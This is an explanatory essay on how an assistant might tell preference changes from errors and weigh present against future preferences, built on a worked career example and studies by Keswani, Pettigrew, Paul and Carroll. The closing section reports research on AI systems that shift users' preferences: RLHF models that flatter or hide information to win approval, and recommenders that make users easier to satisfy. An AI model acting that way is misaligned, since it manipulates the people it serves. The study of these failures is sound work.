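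The explanations also require changes to different parts of Ana's table. Evening classes would raise retraining's score for family time but not change her weights, while a change in her values would change the weights. If the assistant changes a weight when it should have changed a score, it will misjudge every job it evaluates afterwards.

These tests aren't conclusive. Several explanations can be true at once, and Ana may misjudge what she would choose in a hypothetical situation. The assistant should rule out the other explanations before concluding that her values have changed.

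### Preferences formed while answering

A slip is a wrong report of a preference Ana already has. Sometimes she has no preference until the question prompts her to form one, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Small details of the question can then determine her answer.

Framing is the best-known example. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently between the same outcomes when the description changes. Ana might reject a course if told that a quarter of students fail to finish it, but accept it if told that three quarters complete it.

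In a preference reversal, which Paul Slovic and others have studied, a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one she turned down. Ana might choose a safe job over a risky one with a chance of a very large salary, but put a higher price in euros on the risky one, perhaps because a question about money draws her attention to the salary. If her assistant asked for a choice in January and a price in June, it could record a change in her preferences when only the type of question had changed.

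*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which an irrelevant number, the last digits of people's social security numbers, affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The answers people are allowed to give matter too. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. When the only difference was that one patient had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most people preferred to flip a coin if they could. An assistant that saw only the forced choices would conclude that one drink a week mattered a great deal to them.

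When people construct a preference as they answer a question, it may make no sense to ask which of two conflicting answers was wrong, because they had no existing preference to misreport. The assistant can still check whether Ana's answer stays the same when it changes the wording and form of the question. If her answer changes, the assistant should tell her and help her think through the choice, without treating one answer as her real preference.

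### How often people change their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) also used choices between kidney patients in *Moral Change or Noise?*, but to measure how stable people's judgments were. They described each patient with eight facts, including the number of child dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, with gaps of up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

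On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent on pairs where seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less so where the facts were evenly split. People who took more of the facts into account were also less consistent.

So were people who took longer to answer, although this link was modest. The link casts some doubt on the suggestion in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a choice made after long thought is better evidence of someone's values than a hasty one, since a person may think for a long time because she is torn.

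Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple model to each person's answers from each session and checked how well each person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). When they split people at the median on both measures, 147 were stable in their answers and their models, 153 were unstable in both, and 104 were stable in only one.

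Random slips could explain much of this instability. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will differ from one session to the next even if the person's values never change. The prediction errors are somewhat better evidence of real change. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. If people's values stayed the same and they slipped at a constant rate, the model's error rate would be high but flat. For the 153 people who were unstable in both respects, the error rate rose over time for three of the four training sessions. Growing fatigue could also have caused this rise.

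People who gave unstable answers were also harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Newer models might predict better overall, but they can't predict random mistakes.

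Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. If they got tired and took shortcuts, an assistant should trust their early answers, but if they worked out what mattered to them, it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that recorded choices don't show which happened, because they don't include people's reasons.

In the study, members of the public answered questions about imaginary patients over about two weeks, so its results are only a rough guide to how consistent Ana would be about her own career over six months.

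### Slip or change?

Suppose the assistant has ruled out everything except a slip and a change in Ana's preference. It thinks there was a 20% chance that her preference would change between January and June, and that she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If her preference has changed, she says "retrain" with probability 0.9. If it hasn't, she says so with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a change after one contrary answer is

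0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

Each further contrary answer multiplies the odds of a change by nine, provided that the errors are independent. After three, the probability is

0.2 × 0.9³ / (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³) = 0.1458 / 0.1466 ≈ 99.5%

Now suppose the assistant mentioned the course's pass rate each time it asked in June. If mentioning the pass rate misleads Ana once, it will probably mislead her every time. In the extreme case, where all her errors come from this mention, either all three answers are wrong or none is. Three contrary answers then have a probability of 0.9 if her preference has changed and 0.1 if it hasn't, the same as a single answer, so the probability of a change stays at 69%.

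Even a small risk of an error shared across Ana's answers makes them much weaker evidence of what she prefers. The last column below assumes a 5% chance that the description makes her say "retrain" whatever she prefers. Otherwise, each answer has the usual 10% chance of being a slip, independent of the others.

| Contrary answers | Independent errors | Fully shared errors | 5% risk of a misleading description |
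| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 61% |
| 2 | 95% | 69% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 69% | 78% |

With the 5% risk, a fourth contrary answer would lower the figure slightly, to 77%. Even if Ana had changed her mind, she would be fairly likely to have slipped once by then, so four matching answers start to suggest that the description is causing them. The assistant would learn more by asking once with the dropout rate than by asking again with the pass rate.

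The result also depends on the assumed error rate. One contrary answer would raise the probability of a change to 80% if the error rate were 6%, the lowest rate of instability in the kidney study, but only to 50% if it were 20%, the highest. These rates may include real changes of mind as well as errors, but they suggest that the assistant should expect people to make more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones.

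The assistant can also choose a question that better distinguishes a mistake from a real change. Suppose it suspects that Ana has changed from family-centred to interest-centred, and it uses the logistic model of noisy answers with β at 10. As before, a family-centred Ana would say "retrain" by mistake 27% of the time, so one such answer raises the probability of a change from 20% to only 47%. If the assistant instead asks whether she would rather stay or move, a family-centred Ana would say "move" only 8% of the time, compared with 83% for an interest-centred Ana. An answer of "move" would therefore raise the probability of a change from 20% to 71%, even though moving isn't the best option for Ana in either case.

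### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

These calculations assume that Ana's error rate is known. The assistant can't infer her errors from her behaviour without further assumptions, a limit that Armstrong and Mindermann prove and that also applies to learned reward functions.

They explain behaviour with two components. A reward function *R* represents what the person wants, and a planner *p* turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

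π = *p*(*R*)

The observer sees only π, and even someone who knew π perfectly couldn't infer *R* from it, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour. Ana might want to act exactly as she does and always succeed, want the opposite and always fail, or want nothing and act as she does regardless. All three explanations fit everything she will ever do.

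Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes *p* and *R*, and find that this preference doesn't help. Any explanation has to reproduce π, and the three absurd ones add almost nothing to the length needed for that. A sensible explanation also has to include how strong each of the person's biases is in each situation, so it is probably longer. They argue for this last claim but don't prove it. They do prove that, for any reasonable programming language, reversing both *p* and *R*, so that the person incompetently pursues the opposite goal, leaves the length almost unchanged.

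In their example, a poker player called Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She makes the same move in both cases, although her goals are opposite.

Someone who knew Alice could tell which story was true by watching her in other situations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this person would already be making many assumptions about what people want and how they reason. They call these normative assumptions and infer that people share them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

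The result also applies to what Ana says, because speaking is behaviour too. For example, the framing test works only if the assistant assumes that what she wants shouldn't depend on whether she is shown a pass rate or a dropout rate. Ana would probably accept that assumption, but she might not accept that a decision made in anger doesn't count. The assistant can still help her, but someone has to choose the assumptions, and Ana should be able to see them and object.

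### Modelling how people go wrong

One way to make such assumptions explicit is to build particular weaknesses into the model of the person. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. Its example is someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model that treats all mistakes as random would represent this person as valuing smoking.

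They represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward *d* days away by 1/(1 + *kd*). If *k* is 1, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so a person takes the $100. If the same rewards are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so she prefers the $110. But on day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues tested their model on a simulated person who chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the person took a longer route that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A model with only random errors inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The model with temptation treated the detour as evidence that the person was avoiding a weakness, and gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54% agreed. With a margin of error of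 7 points, that is barely distinguishable from an even split, so the experiment shows the inference is reasonable but not that most people would make it.

The same idea suggests a test for Ana. Suppose she says that family comes first but accepts an extra shift whenever her manager offers one for the same evening. The assistant could ask whether she would agree now to an extra shift next month. If she says no, she may put family first but find immediate pay hard to refuse. If she says yes, she may care more about income than she admits. The test still relies on the normative assumption that what she wants for next month is a better guide to her values than what she accepts tonight.

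Other apparent errors come from the simple rules people use to make decisions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models a choice in two stages. The person first simplifies each fact, perhaps by ignoring it or by noticing only whether it passes a threshold, and then combines the results. One participant choosing between kidney patients gave about the same credit for any number of dependents above zero, and considered the years gained only for patients with no dependents.

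Ana may have a rule like this about her mortgage. Suppose she needs to earn €2,500 a month to pay it. In January, she prefers a job paying €2,600 to one paying €2,300 with an extra free evening each week. In June, she prefers a job paying €2,700 with the extra evening to one paying €3,000 without it. Both choices are between €300 a month and a free evening, but she chooses the money in January and the evening in June. Her values are the same in both months, because pay matters a great deal to her below €2,500 and very little above it. An assistant that uses a weighted sum would wrongly conclude that she had made a mistake or changed her values.

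The two-stage models predicted people's choices about as well as standard models did. In groups of 15 and 40 people, the best two-stage model was right 90% of the time in both, compared with 90% and 89% for logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight. Armstrong and Mindermann warn about such cases, where different accounts of someone's reasoning fit her choices equally well. Cousins and colleagues have stronger evidence from simulated people whose rules they wrote themselves. The two-stage model was right about these people 89% of the time, compared with 85% for logistic regression, and it recovered thresholds they had built into the rules. Ana's assistant can go beyond predicting her choices and ask her, "Is there an income below which you'd turn down any job?"

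### What "I can't decide" means

When Ana says she can't decide between staying and retraining, the assistant might assume that she likes both options equally. McElfresh and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 pairs of kidney patients. They made 60 people choose one patient from each pair and let another 62 flip a coin instead.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
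| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin instead, that patient got 77% if the coin flips are split evenly between the two patients, and 89% if they are left out. If people flipped a coin because they liked both patients equally, the even split should have given about 83%. The two groups would match if about 71% of the people who flipped a coin would have picked the more popular patient when forced to choose, so many of them apparently had a leaning but preferred not to act on it.

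In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues wrote possible reasons for indecision as formulas and fitted them to the answers of 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once. Each formula compares the utilities of the options with a threshold. The last column of the table lists what Ana's assistant could do in each case.

| The person is undecided when | Best fit for | A useful response to Ana |
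| --- | --- | --- |
| The options are almost equally good | 27% | Tell her that either would do |
| Both options are good | 21% | Ask whether she can have part of each |
| One option is much better | 10% | Ask what is stopping her |
| Both options are bad | 8% | Look for more options |
| Neither option is better in every respect | 0% | Help her weigh the conflict |

A small neural network fitted another 28% best, and two simple models with no theory of indecision best fitted the remaining 6%. The network usually predicted new answers less accurately than random guessing, because it had learned from only 20 answers per person and mostly memorised them.

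Oddly, one person in ten seemed to be undecided when one option was much better. McElfresh and colleagues admit that this formula seems counterintuitive, and some of the fits are probably accidental because each person gave so few answers. Conflicts between values may still cause indecision, even though the last row is zero, because that row's formula counts any mixture of advantages and disadvantages as a conflict, however lopsided. The study gives good evidence that people are undecided for different reasons, but it can't reliably identify one person's reason, so Ana's assistant should ask for hers.

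### Hard questions and easy ones

A decision that could reasonably go either way can reveal more about a person's preferences than an obvious one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves this for yes-or-no decisions made by someone unsure of the facts. A doctor who treats an unmistakable heart attack reveals nothing about how she weighs a needless treatment against a missed one, because any doctor would do the same. When the symptoms are ambiguous, her decision depends on how much she minds each mistake.

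If a needless action does harm *c* and a missed one does harm 1 − *c*, the best rule is to act whenever the probability that action is right is at least *c*. Suppose Ana would retrain with a 70% chance of finishing the course but not with a 60% chance. Her *c* is then between 0.6 and 0.7, so she minds a failed attempt about 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as a missed opportunity. Asking what she would do with a 99% chance would reveal almost nothing about her *c*.

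Laidlaw and Russell also work out how many decisions an observer needs to see. To estimate *c* to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (*p* × ε)

where *p* measures how common decisions near the threshold are. If the probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, then *p* is 1, and an estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 74 decisions. Ana won't make 74 career choices. But if the assistant picks each question to halve the remaining range, four accurate answers will narrow it to about 6 percentage points.

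Her answers may not be accurate. The main result assumes that the person applies her threshold perfectly. Extensions of it allow for people who ignore some of the facts, but not for people who answer at random when a choice is close. In the kidney study, people were least consistent on the comparisons they found hardest. Under the logistic model, near-even questions are still the best way to measure the exact size of a weight, but the assistant needs several answers because the person could easily have answered any one question differently.

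Easy questions are better for detecting a large change. If Ana had only a 1% chance of making a mistake on a question and the suspected change would reverse her answer, one contrary answer would raise the probability of that change from 20% to 96%. A small change in her values wouldn't reverse an easy answer, so the assistant needs hard questions too.

### Keeping the record up to date

Ana's assistant also needs a rule for combining answers from different dates. Suppose that once a month from January to June, it asks her to choose between staying and retraining. If she switches from "stay" to "retrain" in May and the assistant counts all six answers equally, "stay" still leads four to two in June.

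The simplest remedy is to discount old answers. If each answer counts half as much as the one after it, the May and June answers make up 76% of the total weight, so a real change in May shows up clearly by June. But if Ana says "stay" for five months and then slips once in June, that slip makes up 51%. Discounting by a fifth each month instead would reduce this to 27%, but then a real change in May would have only 49% of the weight in June. No discount rate works well for both cases, because the discount depends on how old an answer is and not on why Ana gave it.

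Another method is to let the weights drift. The assistant assumes that Ana's values can shift a little each month, so it grows less certain of an estimate as the estimate ages. Suppose that in January it estimates her weight on interesting work at 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and allows for monthly drift with a standard deviation of 0.02. By June, the variance has grown from 0.0025 to 0.0045. New answers then suggest a weight of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the standard way to combine them, gives about 0.36. If five years had passed instead of five months, the result would be about 0.45. This method suits someone whose interests develop gradually, but it reacts too slowly if Ana's father dies in May and her priorities change in a week.

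The assistant can look for a sudden change by comparing how well the answers fit a constant preference and a single change at some point between January and June. Suppose Ana preferred staying in January, the chance of a change over the whole period is 20%, spread evenly over the five gaps between answers, and her error rate is 10%. A single "retrain" in June gives a 34% probability that she has changed, lower than the earlier 69% because her answers from February to May are evidence that she hadn't changed by then. If she says "retrain" in both May and June, the probability rises to 83%. If she has changed, she most likely did so between her April and May answers, so the assistant can ask her what happened around then. However, the method needs a regular series of answers and may miss a slow change.

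Keswani and colleagues draw a similar distinction among existing techniques for training AI systems. Giving recent choices more weight is appropriate when people's preferences have changed, and training methods that tolerate noise are appropriate when people have made mistakes. Neither kind of technique identifies whether a person has changed or made a mistake. For people who are still working out what they want, other systems model how those people learn and aim for the preferences they will eventually settle on.

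All of these methods work better if the assistant asks again at set times. If it asks only when Ana complains about her job, it will mostly record her bad days. Asking on a fixed date in an ordinary week avoids this. The assistant should also vary how it describes the choice, so that one misleading description doesn't affect every answer. But repeated questions are tiresome, and they may prompt her to form a preference she wouldn't otherwise have had. Asking every few months is probably enough while nothing is at stake. Waiting is riskier with wishes about medical treatment, because the patient may be unable to answer later.

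The assistant should also check Ana's preference before any step she can't easily undo, such as resigning or paying for the course. It should show her both answers with their dates and ask what has changed. If she can't say, and her answer varies with the wording of the question, she should wait if possible. If she still wants to retrain when the assistant describes the options differently and reminds her of her reasons for staying, her preference has probably changed.

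## Choosing between present and future preferences

Suppose the assistant has learned from its questions that Ana is family-centred today and that staying is her best option. But her choice would affect what she wants later. In the better-paid job, among colleagues who talk about bonuses, she would become income-centred. Retraining would make her interest-centred, and staying would leave her family-centred.

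| Option | What Ana becomes | Utility to Ana now | Utility to Ana afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | Family-centred | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Move | Income-centred | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Retrain | Interest-centred | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Whichever of the three options Ana chooses, including moving or retraining, she will look back and rank it first. She still has to decide how much weight to give her present and future preferences.

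Some choices can leave a person wishing they had chosen differently, whichever option they take. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the level of the book, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

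### Choices that transform the chooser

A transformative choice changes what the chooser values in ways she can't fully foresee. Ana's table makes the problem look easier than it is because it leaves out this uncertainty.

*Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1985) uses "opting" to mean making a big decision that transforms the person who makes it, and contrasts this with converting and drifting. Ana would be opting if she resigned to retrain, and drifting if she accepted one extra shift after another until pay mattered more to her than dinner at home. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2017; first published 2006) suggests that decision theory applies only to ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not at the subatomic scale or in outer space.

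The analogy doesn't show which part of the theory fails. Ana can still list her options and estimate what each would lead to, but she lacks a single utility function for judging the results. The theory might still work if someone could say which function to use, or how to combine several.

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) gives a more specific reason to think that it fails. Her main example is the decision to have a first child. People are supposed to imagine what being a parent would be like for them and compare that with remaining childless. Paul argues that they can't, because nobody knows what a radically new kind of experience is like before having it. She borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what seeing red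 is like only when she first sees it. Until then she can't say whether she will find it joyful or frightening, so she can't put a value on leaving the room.

Paul argues that prospective parents are in the same position. They have no basis for assigning even the rough values that decision theory allows, so in her view a choice based on what parenthood would be like isn't rational, whether or not they choose to have a child. Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she couldn't have learned it any other way. An experience is *personally* transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite is epistemically transformative but rarely personally transformative. For most people, having a child is transformative in both ways.

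Paul considers the reply that people can learn from parents' accounts, or from looking after other people's children. She answers that neither is similar enough to having your own child, and that a guess wouldn't be rational even if it turned out to be right. Decision rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown don't help either. Maximin, for instance, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Both maximin and minimax regret still require someone to judge how good or bad each outcome is.

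Paul's answer about other people's accounts seems too strong in Ana's case. She can have good evidence of how much she would like a new career without knowing what it would be like. For example, most former students of the course, including many with young children, might say they would need double their present pay to return to their old careers. Paul objects that a label such as "delicious" doesn't convey how intense an experience is, but the pay they would require gives some idea of intensity. Ana could also sit in on classes for a week. None of this would settle her choice, though. It helps with epistemic transformation but not with personal transformation, because the former students are reporting what they value *after* the change.

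Ruth Chang, whose account of hard choices Wang summarised, distinguishes in *Transformative Choices* between two ways in which a choice can transform someone. In an event-based transformation, something that follows from the choice, such as holding a newborn child, changes the person. In a choice-based transformation, the choosing itself changes her. Chang argues that the event-based cases, which include Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's, pose no special difficulty for standard theories. An assistant can predict an event-based change from the experience of similar people. But if Ana would become interest-centred by committing herself to interesting work, the change is partly up to her, and a forecast could mislead her into thinking that it isn't.

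### Past, present and future desires

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) compares two theories of what it is rational to do. On the self-interest theory, Ana should do what would be best for her over her whole life, with every period counting equally. On the present-aim theory, she should do what best serves the aims she has now. According to *Parfit's P*, Parfit thought most people had believed the self-interest theory for more than two thousand years, but he preferred a "critical" version of the present-aim theory, which doesn't accept every present aim at face value.

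Parfit argues that, in the self-interest theory, differences between people matter enormously, while differences between times in the same life don't matter at all. Someone who holds this theory tells Ana not to favour her present desires merely because they are present. A moralist can then ask why she should favour her own desires merely because they are hers. If she answers that it matters whose desires they are, a defender of present aims can reply that it also matters when she has them.

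Past desires also challenge the idea that all times count equally. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest and decided to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Her years of wanting to be a musician don't seem to give her much reason to join. But if a desire she has given up shouldn't affect her choice, why should one she hasn't formed yet? One answer is that her future self will have to live with the decision and her past self won't.

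Relying on present desires alone also gives odd results. Erik, another of Pettigrew's characters, can pay an extra £50 into his pension now and receive a trip to a theme park to ride roller coasters when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't enjoy it then. If only his present desires count, he should pay the £50.

Later preferences can't simply replace present ones, however. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she didn't wait, she would love the child once it was born and value having it above any other child she might have had. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but this seems a very poor reason not to wait. In a later paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses a related worry from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that someone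 nudged into a choice that changes her values may approve of the nudge afterwards only because her values have changed. Ana's approval of the better-paid job would be weak evidence for the same reason.

### Averaging across selves

If neither present nor future preferences should have the whole say, they could share it. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group whose members are her past, present and possible future selves, and averaging their utilities. His rule is

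V(*d*) = Σ Pr(*s* | *d*) × Σ αᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*s*)

where *s* runs over the ways things could turn out if she chooses *d*, *i* runs over the selves she has in *s*, and αᵢ is the weight of each self. The weights add up to 1, and they can differ from one outcome to another.

Pettigrew averages a person's utilities across her past, present and future selves but uses only her present probabilities. Beliefs are meant to be true, and her present beliefs should already take account of whatever she knows about her past and future ones. Utilities have no such shared standard, so a future self who cares about income would have a complaint if the present self considered only her own values.

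Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She slightly prefers conformity to directing her own work, but police work offers even less freedom than she wants. If she joined, she would come to value conformity more. Pettigrew gives the conservation job a utility of 5 both now and later, and the police job 3 now and 10 later. If her present self has weight α and her later self has weight 1 − α, joining the police is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), which is more than 5 when α is below 5/7.

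That threshold depends heavily on the police job being worth 10 to Aneri later, which doesn't fit the story well. In the story, police work would suit her later values only "very slightly better" than conservation work suits her present ones. If the police job were worth 5.5 later, she should join only if α were below 0.2.

For Ana, let *a* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *a* the weight of whichever self the option produces. Her options are then worth

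Stay: 0.68

Move: 0.44*a* + 0.76(1 − *a*) = 0.76 − 0.32*a*

Retrain: 0.58*a* + 0.74(1 − *a*) = 0.74 − 0.16*a*

Moving ranks first when *a*, the weight Ana gives her present preferences, is below 0.125, retraining when it is between 0.125 and 0.375, and staying when it is above 0.375. With equal weights on her present and future preferences, staying is worth 0.68, retraining 0.66 and moving 0.60.

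Someone still has to choose *a*. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rule gives little practical guidance, because rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew does suggest what would make some weights more reasonable than others. Drawing on Parfit, he gives more weight to selves closely connected to the present one by shared memories and similar values. He gives some weight to past selves when the present self benefits from their sacrifices, as Ana would if she had saved for ten years to pay for the course. Burri replies that many other considerations also matter and may interact.

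Ana's objection is fair, but she doesn't need an exact weight. The assistant can tell her that staying is the better choice if her present values deserve at least three-eighths of the weight, and ask whether they do. She may find that question much easier to answer than "What is *a*?"

### Putting the selves on one scale

The calculation assumes that 0.76 for an income-centred Ana is more than 0.68 for a family-centred one. Averaging over selves needs a common scale, just as averaging over the possible Anas did. If the assistant adds 0.1 to the income-centred Ana's score for every option, the scores still represent her preferences perfectly. But the average value of moving becomes 0.86 − 0.42*a*, so moving ranks first whenever *a* is below about 0.43, and retraining doesn't rank first at any weight.

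In a group with fixed members, adding 0.1 to one member's utilities wouldn't change how the options rank, because it would raise every option's average by the same amount. Adding 0.1 to the utilities of Ana's income-centred self raises only the value of moving, because that self exists only if she moves. Pettigrew concludes that the selves must share a zero point as well as a unit.

Pettigrew considers several ways of finding a common scale. The zero-one rule gives each self's worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 1. For Ana, staying is then worth 1, retraining 1 − 0.42*a* and moving 1 − *a*, so staying wins if her present self has any weight at all. Pettigrew rejects the rule because imagination would distort the scale. When Michael imagines ever more horrible outcomes, each new worst case raises his utility for everything else, including a lemon ice cream.

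The economist John Harsanyi proposed that one person could compare other people's situations by imagining being in each of their places. Ana would have to do this for a self she may be unable to imagine. Another method looks for two things whose value hasn't changed. If Aneri likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as she ever did, they could set a common scale for her past and present preferences. But once she is a police officer, she pictures eating the ice cream as part of that life, which she now values more than she used to. At most, the extra pleasure of having chocolate instead of vanilla has stayed the same, which fixes the scale's unit but not its zero point.

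Pettigrew's own answer is to compare differences. In Ana's table, the score for moving rises from 0.44 to 0.76 as her values change, a gain of 0.32. The gap she now sees between staying and moving is 0.24. Ana would therefore have to judge that the gain is a third larger than the gap. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them. This seems right for someone who has already changed and remembers her old values, but Ana has to decide before she changes. The assistant could ask people who have made similar moves, and it should try several scales to see whether its advice changes.

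The level of detail used to describe the outcomes may also affect the choice. In Pettigrew's 2018 text, a draft of a book published in 2020, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. Adopting is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. When Pettigrew separates the outcomes in which Sophie is an introvert from those in which she is an extrovert, the value of adopting falls to 0. But this second calculation includes a one-in-three chance that the parent becomes certain of the wrong temperament, which contradicts the beliefs set out earlier in the example. If the probabilities match those beliefs, adopting is worth 2 again. Pettigrew also argues more generally that the result of his rule can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. He recommends including everything that any of the person's selves would care about. Ana's assistant therefore shouldn't drop a concern from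 the table because she is indifferent to it now, if she might care about it later.

### Preferences that the system can change

So far, Ana's options have changed her and the assistant has only advised. An assistant can also change what she wants through its own actions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a model for such cases, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

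- a set of states of the world, *s*
- a set of "cognitive states" of the person, θ, covering preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things
- a set of actions that the system can take, *a*
- a rule that gives the probability of the next *s* and the next θ, given the present ones and the system's action
- a reward function *R*θ for each θ, which scores every step as someone in that cognitive state would score it

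An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, so the best policy, or rule for acting, is the one with the highest expected total reward. When preferences can change, each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same step can have a different score for each state. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

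In the paper's first example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates being shown more at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences. The system should never show him conspiracy theories if it follows his original preferences, but should always show them if it follows his altered ones.

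Most people will side with the original Bob, but the numbers in the model don't justify that choice. Suppose the system instead encourages Bob to exercise. He hates the idea, would love it once he started, and would lose interest again if the encouragement stopped. The model could be identical, yet many people would now side with the altered Bob. Carroll and colleagues infer that the right objective may depend on facts that the model leaves out.

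They compare eight objectives that a designer could choose.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Appeal | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Score each step by the person's preferences at that step, then add up | The person living through each moment judges it | A system can score well by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Score every step by her preferences at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence she ends up approving of is allowed |
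| Initial reward | Score every step by her preferences at the start | There seems to be no point in changing her | It can lock in her early views, and can still favour changing her |
| Natural-shifts reward | Score each step by the preferences she might have had by then without the system, weighted by their probability | It leaves room for her to develop | It gives up on helping her develop better than she would alone, and can still favour unwanted influence |
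| Constrained real-time reward | Use real-time reward, but only allow policies that leave her preferences to evolve as they would have without the system | It rules out influence | Often little besides inaction is left |
| Myopic reward | Score only the next step, by her present preferences | The system can't plan to profit from changing her | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
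| Privileged reward | Score every step by one chosen set of preferences | It works if the choice is right | Someone has to choose, and the system may still move her away from the chosen preferences |
| ParetoUD | Allow only policies that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction. Among these, pick one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another | No possible self is worse off than without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |

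Initial reward fails less obviously than the others. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it, rating each step at −10. A system that served only his initial preferences would still push him into poetry and keep him there, even if he was miserable. The change in his preferences wouldn't help the system meet its objective, but would be a side effect of the life he originally wanted.

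Some existing AI systems have similar objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles optimising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, and a model can learn to win their approval by flattering them or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues note that these comparisons are simplified.

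The objectives lead to different recommendations for Ana. Initial reward evaluates every option by the family-centred Ana's preferences, so the assistant recommends staying. Final reward evaluates each option by the preferences Ana would have after choosing it, and moving scores highest at 0.76, narrowly ahead of retraining at 0.74. With staying as inaction, ParetoUD allows only staying, because the family-centred Ana prefers it to both alternatives.

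ParetoUD could still be useful if the assistant looked for more options. Suppose Ana's employer could give her more interesting projects for the same pay and hours, raising her score for interesting work from 0.3 to 0.5. All three possible Anas would prefer this to her job as it is now, so the assistant could recommend it without deciding which of them matters most.

However, the objective can protect either Ana's present life or the one she would have drifted into, depending on what counts as inaction. If she would have accepted the better-paid job without the assistant's help, inaction means moving. Only moving is then allowed, because an interest-centred Ana would rather move than stay, and an income-centred Ana would rather move than retrain. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define, and advise more caution about influence in those cases.

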